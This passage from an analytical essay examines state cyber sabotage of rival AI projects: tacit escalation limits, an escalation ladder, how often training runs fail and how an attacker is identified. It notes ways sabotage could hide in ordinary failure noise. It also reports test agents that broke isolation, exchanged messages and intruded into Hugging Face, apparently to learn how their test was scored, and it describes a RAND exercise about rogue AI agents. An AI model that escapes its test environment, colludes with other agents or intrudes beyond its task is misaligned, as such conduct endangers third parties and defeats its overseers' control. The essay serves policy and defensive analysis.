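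Schelling then gave the partners conflicting interests. If both chose heads, one would get $3 and the other $2. If both chose tails, the amounts would be reversed. Of the 22 people who stood to get less from heads, 15 chose it anyway, because they expected their partners to choose heads and the smaller prize was better than nothing.

Schelling thought limits in war worked in much the same way. "No poison gas" is a limit both armies can recognise, while "some gas" would require them to agree on how much, where and against whom. During the Korean War, according to Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, the United States didn't use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu River into China. Its enemies didn't attack American bases in Japan, and they attacked American ships only from the shore. Within those limits, both sides fought as hard as they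 could. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* explains that Schelling saw the moves in a limited war as bargaining, partly over how to fight the war itself.

A state sabotaging a rival's AI development could observe a few limits of this kind. It could copy files without altering them, corrupt software without breaking machines, or attack a data centre without touching the power station that also supplies a city. A limit on the length of the delay would be much less useful. Two governments could hardly keep to a tacit rule against delaying each other by more than 40 days if neither could tell how long a delay an operation had caused.

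### Constant competition below the level of war

Fischerkeller, a researcher at a US defence institute, and Harknett, a political scientist, argue in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (2018) that states have already developed unspoken limits on hacking. In their view, states infer these limits from one another's conduct. They hack one another continuously to gain an advantage but avoid effects that would amount to armed conflict. Fischerkeller and Harknett call this "agreed competition", adapting the term "agreed battle" from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn.

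In a follow-up essay on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that open negotiation is the right way to set rules for armed conflict, but that tacit bargaining works better for competition short of it (*Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, 2018). They want American hackers to contest rivals' operations constantly, so that the rivals learn which ones the United States will accept. In *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence 'Agreed Competition'* (2019), they say this could influence where the limits end up.

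This might work for the theft of AI models, which a rival would probably attempt many times. If American hackers disrupted every Chinese attempt to steal model weights but didn't interfere with spying on officials' emails, Beijing could work out the rule. Sabotage of a frontier AI project would be much rarer, so rivals would have few chances to learn, and a victim can't learn from a clandestine operation it doesn't discover.

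The main objection is that each side may infer a different limit. In a separate paper, also called *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, Fischerkeller (2018) concedes that the competition is still maturing and that states may disagree about which operations are acceptable. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005), an American politics blog, makes a similar criticism of Schelling, arguing that he wrongly assumed both sides would interpret signals sent through force in roughly the same way.

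The United States and China could easily disagree about which cyber operations against AI are acceptable. Washington might conclude from two decades of mutual hacking that an operation is acceptable if nothing breaks and nobody gets hurt, while Beijing might conclude that copying data is acceptable but altering it is not. Most of the publicly known intrusions between them involved copying, so both rules fit the record about equally well. The two governments might discover their disagreement only after an American agency had corrupted a Chinese training run, thinking this was acceptable. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that placed access in American infrastructure for possible later use, is already hard to classify under either rule.

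Other critics doubt that hacking has its own limits, separate from the wider rivalry between states. A reply on Lawfare praised the idea of learning through tacit bargaining but disputed that there is a separate agreed competition confined to cyberspace. This objection seems right for AI, since Washington can respond to a hack with tighter chip controls and Beijing with restrictions on minerals. How much hacking each will tolerate probably depends on the rest of their relationship.

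An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, suggests that most states' conduct in cyberspace is closer to the *fait accompli* than to bargaining by threat. In a *fait accompli*, a state takes what it wants and leaves the rival to decide whether to fight over it. If so, much of what looks like an agreed limit may only show what the victim thought wasn't worth a fight. A review in the same magazine of a later book by Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett found the book's description of the competition stronger than its policy advice. Their account explains why so much hacking stays below the level of war, but it is less helpful for predicting how a government would react to a kind of hacking it hasn't experienced.

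### What the United States has tolerated

In 2015 the US government announced that hackers had stolen the personnel and background-check records of about 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. The records described the finances and family ties of people with access to secrets, information that could help a foreign agency recruit or blackmail them. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect, but said that "you have to kind of salute" the hackers and that the United States would have done the same if it could. He later told Congress that the theft wasn't an attack, because the hackers hadn't destroyed or manipulated the data.

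The Obama administration never formally accused Beijing of the theft and announced no sanctions over it. China denied responsibility and later said it had arrested some criminals. The theft seriously harmed American intelligence, so Washington can't have reacted mildly because it thought the theft unimportant. Clapper distinguished taking data from changing it, and by that standard copying a model's weights would be tolerated but altering a few of them would not.

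The United States doesn't tolerate all copying, however. It has long distinguished between spying for national security, which it does itself, and stealing trade secrets to help companies. In 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers with such theft, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions. That September, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement didn't cover ordinary espionage or sabotage.

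The evidence on whether China kept the agreement is mixed. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported that successful intrusions by Chinese groups it tracked had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in 2014, more than a year before the agreement, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces at the time, which may have disrupted their hacking. The remaining hackers may also have become harder to detect. In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China was well outside the agreement, and the next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing data from dozens of companies. China denied the allegations. The agreement may have reduced commercial theft for a while but didn't end it.

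Frontier AI makes the American distinction harder to apply. A Chinese agency that stole an American model's weights could give them to the armed forces, a Chinese company or both. Giving them to the armed forces would be ordinary espionage, while giving them to a company would break the 2015 agreement, even though the break-in might be identical. Chinese officials may also see the distinction as self-serving, and could reasonably argue that a strong AI industry is a matter of national security. The United States might soon want to blur the distinction too. Jacob Stokes's advice in the CNAS report is to prepare to steal Chinese AGI technology, and he thinks China's own alleged record of theft would justify doing so.

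The dispute over distillation shows that the United States may react strongly to copying even without an ordinary break-in. In September 2026, American security agencies publicly accused four Chinese developers by name. The United States had never made so formal an accusation over the personnel files, although that theft involved breaking into a government network. But naming companies is easier than accusing a government, and the agencies did not say that Beijing had ordered the copying. Trump and Xi were also due to discuss AI in Washington that month, so the accusation doesn't suggest that either side saw the dispute as close to war.

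### Biden's list

States can also try to set limits by announcing them. In Geneva in June 2021, Biden gave Putin a list of 16 sectors, including energy and water, that he said should be off limits to attack "by cyber or any other means". A month earlier, criminals thought to be in Russia had attacked Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, which shut its main pipeline for several days. Biden said he had asked Putin how he would feel if hackers did the same to Russia's oil pipelines.

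The meeting's results are hard to judge. Less than three weeks later, another criminal group believed to be in Russia attacked software used by hundreds of businesses. Biden called Putin to demand action, and the group's websites went offline a few days later, though nobody publicly established why. Russia arrested several alleged members in January 2022, but cooperation largely ended after it invaded Ukraine the next month.

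The list had weaknesses as a limit. The 16 sectors that the US government classed as critical covered much of the economy, from dams to commercial buildings, so Moscow could doubt that Biden would respond to every attack on them. Targets and attackers could also dispute what belonged on it. In September 2021, a criminal group that had promised to spare critical infrastructure attacked a grain cooperative in Iowa. The cooperative said it was essential to the food supply, and the hackers answered that it wasn't large enough to count.

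An AI developer could have the same argument with a foreign government. Information technology was one of the 16 sectors, so Biden's warning, read literally, may already have covered American AI companies. But he was probably thinking of services that people depend on every day, not models in training. He also gave the list to Russia, not China.

### The MAIM ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues offer the most detailed ranking of hostile acts against AI projects, an escalation ladder that orders the acts by severity and marks where a conflict changes in kind. A state starts by spying on the rival's project. If it decides to interfere, it can tamper with the weights or training data, or degrade training without being noticed. If that is too weak or too slow, it can openly disable cooling or power by cyber means. The next step is to attack data centres physically, with missiles or other means.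 At the top, the state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI, and the conflict may continue up the existing escalation ladder towards nuclear war.

The next table pairs each rung with the nearest real case.

| Rung | Against an AI project | Nearest case | How the victim reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading research plans and test results | Theft of US personnel files, 2015 | Criticised its own security and announced no sanctions |
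| Covert sabotage | Tampering with weights or quietly spoiling training | Stuxnet | Played down the damage and kept enriching uranium |
| Overt sabotage | Visibly disabling power or cooling by cyber means | The hack of Sony Pictures, 2014 | Imposed sanctions |
| Physical attack | Destroying a data centre with missiles or drones | Iran's strikes in the Gulf, March 2026 | Was already fighting Iran |
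| Wider hostilities | Attacking cities, ports or armed forces | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Fought back |

The boundary between espionage and covert sabotage is well supported in practice, since Clapper drew a similar one. Governments have usually judged an intrusion by what it did to the data or who profited. Copying model weights for a government's own use is espionage by either standard, while tampering with them is sabotage. A state whose best model was stolen might still react more strongly than the United States did in 2015, because it could lose its lead.

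The boundary between covert and overt sabotage is less clear. It depends on whether people can see the damage, however bad it is. In November 2010, Iran's president admitted that malicious software had affected what he called a limited number of centrifuges. The sabotage was now public, but Iran still didn't treat it as the start of a war. The Sony attack was obvious from the beginning. Hackers erased data across the film studio's network and threatened cinemas that showed its comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The United States blamed North Korea, but Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism" rather than an act of war. Visibility probably matters mainly because governments find it harder to ignore damage their public knows about.

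Neither victim came close to losing anything it considered essential, either. A film studio matters far less to a government than a frontier AI project would, and Iran could replace its centrifuges. The cases show that governments can tolerate some destructive hacking, but not how much.

The line between cyber sabotage and physical attack is the easiest to recognise. It is a poor guide to harm, because a hacker who blacks out a city could hurt more people than a drone that hits an unfinished data centre. But anyone can tell a missile from malicious code once the code is found, while agreeing on the harm may take months. Schelling's reasoning therefore suggests that a state may draw the line by the type of weapon used, even though lawyers look mainly at the effects.

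There is least evidence about the highest levels of escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine that an attack on a data centre might lead to a wider war. States have bombed data centres in two recent wars, but in both cases the wider war had already begun.

The ladder's order is therefore plausible, but neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have adopted it. Wildeford and Delaney warn that the rules could be much less clear in a contest over superintelligence than they were in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to clarify the ladder in advance, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* goes further and says the United States must make clear that it will retaliate against a rival's destabilising AI project. China would then know what Washington objects to, but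 would still have to work out what Washington meant by "destabilising".

### Would cyber sabotage of AGI provoke large-scale retaliation?

In the CNAS report, Stokes considers what the United States could do as a "laggard state" if China pulled ahead, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. One option is to sabotage China's AGI systems through physical infiltration or hacking. Stokes argues that the response might be limited because states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal conduct short of war, according to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news article. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* calls this assumption reasonable because Chinese state hackers have attacked American infrastructure so often.

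The argument is sound within limits, but the two countries have mostly come to accept spying and the placing of hidden access. Neither is publicly known to have wrecked a major project of the other's. Erasing the models of China's leading developer would be a cyberattack, but one with little in common with the intrusions that made cyberattacks seem normal. Those intrusions are a better precedent for quietly degrading a training run, though still a weak one.

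The value of the target also matters. Stokes imagines a China that has AGI or is about to get it. If Chinese leaders thought AGI would make their country much richer and safer, they would care more about losing it than the United States cared about losing personnel files. Stokes also expects AGI to produce new cyber weapons, so the United States might be provoking the country best equipped to hack it back. Retaliation against American AI companies could stay well short of war and still harm the United States more than the sabotage had helped it.

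Stokes is more convincing about bombing. He calls it the most dangerous option and says it would cross a major threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. This needs a small qualification, because American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea, and in 1999 American bombs killed three people in the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called a mistake. But the United States has never openly chosen to bomb Chinese territory, and it held back from bombing across the Yalu even during the Korean War. Since that limit lasted through the war, either government is unlikely to cross it by accident.

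The reaction in Chinese state media gives some support to Stokes's distinction. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a Global Times commentary on his report, calls talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism and points out that both countries have nuclear weapons, but it doesn't mention his proposal for cyber sabotage. The omission may mean little, since bombing was the more sensational proposal, and a newspaper commentary doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything. The article also says that the global digital order would collapse if countries could label each other's supercomputers and power grids strategic threats, an objection that would apply to cyberattacks as well as bombing.

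### Attacks on data centres in wartime

On 1 March 2026, after the United States had begun a military campaign against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Even in open war, Iran gave a military reason for attacking a commercial building. According to Brookings, Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

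The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that Amazon concluded in September that it couldn't recover data that customers had stored only at two of the sites. Most customers had been able to resume work elsewhere using backups or other copies.

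In October, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Russians had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around. The sites contained supercomputers built on American chips that Russia can't easily replace, so the Council on Foreign Relations expects the damage to hold back Russian AI, which was already years behind. A few days later Ukraine hit another data centre, which Russia's largest bank was still building.

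Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. An enemy can easily recognise retaliation in kind as a limit, because it doesn't introduce a new type of target. But it doesn't necessarily keep the damage down. So many people used Yandex's services that an attack on three sites disrupted daily life across Russia.

These attacks make it harder to argue that commercial data centres are outside the normal range of military targets. Iran's security chief said in October that data centres and undersea cables in the region would be targets if the fighting resumed. But Iran and Ukraine chose their targets in wars that had already started, so their choices are weak evidence of what China would do if a missile struck one of its data centres in peacetime, when the missile itself would be the main provocation.

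### What would put AI sabotage out of bounds

A government is more likely to treat sabotage as unacceptable if it does physical damage, harms civilians, spreads indiscriminately, has lasting effects or hits something the government has called vital. These features often occur together, and there is no agreed threshold at which they make an operation unacceptable.

Physical damage and harm to civilians are the easiest effects of a cyberattack to recognise. If hackers ruin a data centre's cooling system, photographs of the damage can persuade people who would never read a report on corrupted software. If they also cut power to a hospital, the government has to answer to its citizens and may not be able to respond as quietly as it did to earlier thefts. The fuel shortages after the Colonial Pipeline attack help explain why Biden raised the matter with Putin in person, although criminals had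 carried out the attack and the pipeline itself was undamaged.

Malware that spreads beyond its target can turn an operation against one country into a dispute with many. In 2017 NotPetya, which the United States and Britain later attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukrainian tax software to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion and called the attack reckless and indiscriminate. The United States imposed sanctions in 2018 and charged six Russian officers in 2020, but it did not use force. AI developers share a lot of software, so sabotage aimed at one Chinese company through a common program could easily reach developers in Europe or the United States.

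It is harder to judge at the time whether the damage will last. A company that finds its checkpoints gone may not know for days whether another copy exists, and its government may have to respond before then. Both governments have more room to back down if the disruption is temporary. The victim may have less reason to hold back after a permanent loss, especially of chips that it can't buy again.

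A target's importance to the victim may matter more than any of these, but a saboteur can easily misjudge it. Hackers might consider a company's next model an ordinary commercial product while its government is counting on that model to keep up with a rival. A warning could prevent this mistake if it were narrow enough to be believed. If Washington gave Beijing a list like Biden's, Washington would have to specify whether the list included a model in training, and Beijing would probably ask whether American agencies would leave DeepSeek alone in return.

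## Can the victim tell sabotage from an accident, and find out who did it?

When an AI training run fails, its owner may have to work out whether anyone attacked it, who carried out the attack and who ordered it. If the sabotage is clandestine, the first question is often the hardest, because training runs frequently fail for other reasons. Governments have become fairly good at finding out who carried out an attack, though it can take months. Sometimes no human ordered the attack, as when AI agents broke into a company's systems in July 2026.

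### How often training fails by itself

Meta's training run for Llama 3 stopped 466 times in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, which is roughly one every three hours on a cluster of 16,384 chips. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the rest.

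Larger clusters fail more often. Meta's jobs on 1,024 chips ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures, according to *TrainMover* (2024). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which draws on Meta's more recent experience, reports that something fails every 18 minutes with about 100,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues also classified 678 unexpected interruptions to training on about 32,000 chips and found only seven with an unknown cause.

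Those seven may not be the only places to look for sabotage, because the log mostly records which part failed. It lists 155 faults in the chips' memory. If an intruder had made some of that memory wear out early, the engineers would probably have put those failures in the same category.

Some failures raise no alarm. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong number and the computer keeps using it. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it was training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In Meta's log, 37 interruptions involved silent corruption or other numerical errors. Engineers traced them all to seven servers, but some investigations took several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly become enormous.

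ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has had similar trouble. In three months, its monitoring system recorded 38,236 failures that produced an error signal and 5,948 that didn't, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). The system looked for the silent failures by checking for fivefold jumps in measures of how well training was going, so it caught them only after the damage had begun. A saboteur who made a model worse very gradually might never cause such a jump.

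Training speed also varies in healthy runs. Llama 3's changed by 1 to 2% over the day because midday heat affected the chips. A saboteur could hide a 1% slowdown in that variation, but the slowdown would delay a year's work by less than four days.

Where the errors appear can help engineers rule out a faulty chip. Meta's engineers built a test that runs identical training steps on many servers and flags any whose results differ, which would reveal a faulty chip. If the same software also produces the errors on healthy servers, a faulty chip can't explain them, though an ordinary bug still could. The test would miss sabotage that made every server give the same wrong answer, as fast16 could do within its victims' networks.

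### How much one suspicious trace proves

Suppose a company finds that an unexplained login occurred shortly before an unexplained failure. Whether this points to sabotage depends on how common sabotage is and how often such logins occur before sabotage and before accidents. With invented numbers, suppose one in 200 unexplained failures is sabotage, and such a login occurs before 60% of sabotages and 2% of accidents.

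Out of 10,000 unexplained failures, 50 would be sabotage, and 30 of those would show the trace. The other 9,950 would be accidents, and 199 of those would show it too. By Bayes' rule, the probability of sabotage given the trace is therefore

(0.005 × 0.6) / (0.005 × 0.6 + 0.995 × 0.02) = 13%

A government in a crisis with a rival might assume at first that one in ten unexplained failures is sabotage. The same login would then make it 77% sure that the failure was sabotage.

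| Starting belief | No trace found | One trace | Two independent traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 0.2% | 13% | 82% |
| 1 in 10 | 4% | 77% | 99% |

The higher starting belief may be reasonable, since a rival is probably more likely to attack during a crisis. But if the true rate of sabotage is still one in 200, about 87% of the failures that the government is 77% sure were sabotage will be accidents.

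A second suspicious trace helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Two odd logins caused by the same misconfigured account should count as one trace. Investigators also search harder in a crisis, so they find more oddities in accidents as well as in sabotage. If they found a suspicious trace in 90% of sabotages and 10% of accidents, a government that initially put the chance of sabotage at 10% should raise it only to 50% after they found one, even though they had become better at spotting real attacks.

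### The heat plant that suspected its contractor

In a Polish case, the victim mistook sabotage for an accident. At about 7 a.m. on 29 December 2025, a steam turbine shut down at a plant that supplies heat to some 50,000 people. Maintenance was under way, so the operator assumed that the contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the event for information only. Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, treated the shutdown as a possible attack because it knew of similar events elsewhere, according to its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. That knowledge gave it good reason to think an attack more likely than the operator did, and the shutdown did turn out to be an attack.

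Confirming the attack and reconstructing how it happened took more than three months. The plant's staff had restored its controllers to factory settings and reloaded their software from backups. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. The hackers had also damaged the device they had entered through, so investigators couldn't recover anything useful from it. The staff had begun repairs at about 7:30, but the hackers stayed in the network until after 10.

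An AI developer would also have to choose between recovering quickly and investigating thoroughly. Software that restarts a failed run within minutes saves a lot of computing time, but it could overwrite evidence of what caused the failure. Preserving that evidence every time would be impractical on a cluster that has 80 failures a day.

Finding an intruder doesn't prove sabotage either. Rid and Buchanan (2014) point out in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that hackers may not understand the network they have entered and can accidentally damage it while exploring. A spy who crashed a training run while searching for model weights could easily look like a saboteur.

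### What identifies an attacker

Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as reducing uncertainty on three levels. On the technical level, investigators study how the attackers got in and what their code did. On the operational level, they combine this with other information to work out what kind of operation it was and what sort of organisation could have run it. On the strategic level, senior analysts and leaders decide who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next, because computer code rarely reveals a motive.

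The technical clues vary a lot in quality.

| Clue | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reused code | Duqu, a spying program, shared important parts with Stuxnet | Many hackers use the same common tools |
| Reused servers | US charges against five Chinese officers in 2014 cited the internet infrastructure they had used | Attackers can hijack other people's computers |
| Working hours | The same officers' systems went quiet at lunchtime and at weekends in Shanghai | Easy to fake |
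| Language | Careto, another spying program, contained Spanish slang | Easy to fake |
| Mistakes | A hacker in the Anonymous group once forgot to hide his internet address | Careful attackers make fewer |
| Special knowledge | Stuxnet's makers knew technical details of Iran's centrifuges | An insider may have supplied it |

The special knowledge an attack required could be the most useful clue to who sabotaged an AI project. An attacker who corrupts a training run for weeks without setting off an alarm has probably studied the developer's code closely. That rules out most hackers but not the developer's own staff. Rid and Buchanan advise investigators to suspect insider help more strongly when an attack required hard-to-get information.

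Investigators can trace a hack to an organisation by identifying one of the hackers. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike linked a hacker's online name to a man who had posted photographs of his office. Details in the photographs helped the researcher place the office at a Chinese military headquarters in Shanghai.

The best evidence may come from outside the victim's network. In 1998 American investigators discovered Moonlight Maze, a spying campaign against the Pentagon and other agencies. Besides the computer evidence, they used intercepted communications and human sources, and checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An AI company has no such sources, so it would probably need its government's help to identify a skilled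 attacker.

Investigators are also inclined to find the culprit they expect. If an American AI developer were sabotaged, the obvious suspect would be China.

### False flags

Attackers can exploit these expectations by planting evidence against someone else. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. It took down the official website, and some spectators couldn't print their tickets. Security researchers soon found resemblances to the work of hacking groups associated with North Korea, China and Russia.

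The strongest clue seemed to be a hidden record of the tools used to build the software, which exactly matched the record in a program by Lazarus, a North Korean group. But the security company Kaspersky noticed that the rest of the code depended on newer tools than the record showed. Someone had apparently copied the record from the North Korean program. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, in a case that also covered NotPetya. Russia denied involvement.

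Kaspersky exposed the forgery because the attackers had made it carelessly. It would have been much harder to detect if it had matched the rest of the code. Planting that evidence was also risky, because investigators are more suspicious of a clue that seems too convenient.

An attacker can also make sabotage look like the work of criminals. According to ESET, a Slovak security company, the Russian group Sandworm attacked logistics companies in Ukraine and Poland in October 2022 and disguised the destruction as ransomware, which criminals use to demand money for restoring files. An AI developer that lost its checkpoints and received a ransom demand might likewise blame criminals, at least until it tried to pay.

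### Two culprits for the attacks on Poland

The heat plant's attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a larger heat plant on the same day. Security software blocked the malicious program at the larger plant, which supplies almost half a million customers, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). The farms kept producing electricity, although the local grid operator lost remote contact with them.

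Investigators then named different groups. ESET (2026) attributed the attack to Sandworm with medium confidence, because the destructive program and the attackers' methods resembled Sandworm's earlier work. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers the hackers had used largely overlapped with those of a different group, Static Tundra. It thought the program's resemblance to Sandworm's was too general to show who wrote it, and couldn't determine whether Sandworm had taken part.

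Both groups are thought to be Russian. Sandworm belongs to military intelligence, according to American prosecutors, while The Hacker News (2026) reports that Static Tundra is linked to the Federal Security Service, Russia's domestic security agency. The investigators therefore disagreed about the group but not the country. Zetter's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland's Energy Grid Used a Wiper* reports that Polish officials also blamed Russia. Which group was responsible may hardly matter to a government deciding whether to impose sanctions on Russia, but it matters more to one that wants to know whether the attack was an isolated decision by one agency or part of a wider campaign.

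Lee explains in *The Problems with Seeking and Avoiding True Attribution to Cyber Attacks* that analysts invent a name like "Sandworm" to group related intrusions, which is a different task from identifying the people or state behind them. Two companies can also group the same intrusions differently.

A group's past isn't a reliable guide to what it will do next. The attack on Poland was the first destructive operation that anyone had publicly attributed to Static Tundra. A group that has spent years copying AI companies' files could likewise start altering those files, and its victims might at first mistake the sabotage for more spying.

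### The attack on DeepSeek

In late January 2025, as its chatbot was becoming famous, DeepSeek restricted new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. QAX, a Chinese security company, described floods of junk traffic, some of it from networks of hijacked computers. It also said that attempts to guess passwords had come from internet addresses in the United States, and Chinese state media publicised this claim.

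An American IP address is weak evidence that an attacker is American, and even weaker evidence that the US government is responsible, because hackers anywhere can use computers in the many US data centres that rent them out. The attackers could have been criminals, pranksters or a state, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which. DeepSeek was also attracting huge numbers of new users at the time, so outsiders couldn't easily tell how much of the disruption came from the attacks and how much from ordinary demand.

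The attacks that QAX described also affected DeepSeek's public service, and nothing published suggests that they damaged a model in training. They would have been a poor way to delay DeepSeek's research. But the case shows how easily an accusation can start when one country's AI company embarrasses another's.

### Who gave the order

Governments can hide their role in an attack by getting others to carry it out. Technical evidence may then identify the hackers without showing who is paying them. *Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes a way to assess when states are likely to use proxies, so that investigators don't rely on technical evidence alone.

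In 2012 someone flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic. *Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (2014) recounts that an Islamist group claimed responsibility, while Senator Joe Lieberman blamed Iran and researchers disagreed. It took until 2016 for American prosecutors to charge seven Iranians, who they said worked for private companies on behalf of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By then, the United States and Iran had negotiated a nuclear agreement and begun to carry it out.

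Even if the hackers are soldiers, the victim may not know how senior an official ordered the sabotage. An officer might have exceeded instructions, or a leader might have approved spying but not sabotage. International law makes the state responsible in both cases. The victim will still want to know when deciding how to respond, because it can infer much less about its rival's intentions from a rogue officer's operation than from one the president approved.

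### Why an aggressive rival gives others cover

A victim is most likely to suspect the country that seems most likely to attack, which makes attacking safer for other countries. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows this mathematically. In its model, several potential attackers face one defender, who sees only an imperfect signal of who attacked and wants to punish only the guilty. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then face less risk of retaliation, so they become more aggressive too.

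An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that in a given year there is a 6% chance that China sabotages an American AI developer and a 2% chance that Russia does. If an attack leaves no useful clues, the United States should think China is 75% likely to be responsible and Russia 25%. If the chance of a Chinese attack rises to 18%, Russia's share of the suspicion falls to 10%, even though Russia hasn't changed its behavior. Russia might then feel safe enough to triple its attacks. Suspicion would return to 75% and 25%, but there would be three times as many attacks.

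A third country might also want the United States and China to clash. Russia, for example, could delay an American project and then benefit again if Washington punished Beijing for it. That would give Russia a reason to plant evidence pointing to China rather than merely hide its own role. This motive goes beyond the basic model, in which attackers want the benefits of their own attacks and fear retaliation. North Korea or a smaller AI power could have a similar motive, though probably few countries could corrupt a frontier training run without being noticed.

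Even if China were innocent of an attack, it could have trouble proving it. The worse its reputation for hacking, the more easily someone else can frame it. The risk of being framed gives Beijing some reason to help an American investigation, but helping might reveal how it watches other countries' hackers.

Better attribution doesn't always strengthen deterrence. Baliga and colleagues find that reducing false alarms strengthens it, but that detecting more attacks whose perpetrators are hard to identify can weaken it, as can demanding too much certainty about the culprit. An AI company would therefore help its government deter sabotage by getting better at ruling out accidents, but might not help by merely reporting more suspicious failures.

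### AI agents that attack without orders

The attacker may now also be an AI agent that no human told to attack. In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR, an AI evaluation organisation, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the intrusion. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had been exchanging messages. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. So investigators could identify the agents responsible, but nobody had ordered the intrusion.

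If those agents had broken into a Chinese AI developer instead, Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated intrusions from a leading American company. An accident would have seemed unlikely, and OpenAI itself might not have known about the intrusions for a week. Even then, Beijing would have had to take the American company's word for what had happened. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, reports that governments in a series of crisis exercises depended on the information the AI developer chose to share. A developer would probably share less with a foreign government.

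Such incidents also give real saboteurs an excuse. A state caught corrupting a rival's training run could claim that an experimental agent had escaped from a test, which would have sounded absurd a few years ago. Investigators could check the claim against records from the agent's developer, if it kept them and was willing to hand them over.

AI also weakens some of the older clues. One of the destructive programs used in Poland was probably written largely by a language model, and CERT Polska concluded that it had too few distinctive features to help identify the attackers. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that used another model's progress in breaking into a system. An investigator of a similar attack might find two sets of traces and have to work out whether the intruders were connected.

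### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has tested how people might respond to a major cyberattack without knowing who was behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. About 50 people took part in total, roughly a third of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president.

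In the first stage of the exercise, a cyberattack took over vehicles, drones and robots and disrupted power and water systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. The players didn't know who was responsible. In the second stage, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that were outside anyone's control and spreading around the world.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

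| Presumed attacker | What players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and act to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| An AI agent outside human control | Cooperate quickly to lock down networks | Essential partner |

The players recognised that these responses were incompatible. A government that had mobilised against China in the first week would have needed China's help in the second. They found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they favoured more aggressive action.

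The exercise is limited evidence about AI sabotage. The simulated attack killed people and spread across the country. Corrupting one company's training run would give leaders less reason to act immediately. Most players were analysts, who might behave differently with real responsibility. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs and didn't report how many players favoured each response. Still, leaders would need to identify the attacker after milder attacks too, since the United States wouldn't want to sanction China for something that Russia or a runaway AI agent had done.

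Players asked for ways to find out quickly where an AI agent came from and whether an attack was deliberate. They also wanted a confidential channel to Beijing, set up before a crisis, for dealing with rogue agents. Such a channel could also help after a suspicious training failure, though either side might lie.

### What governments know but don't publish

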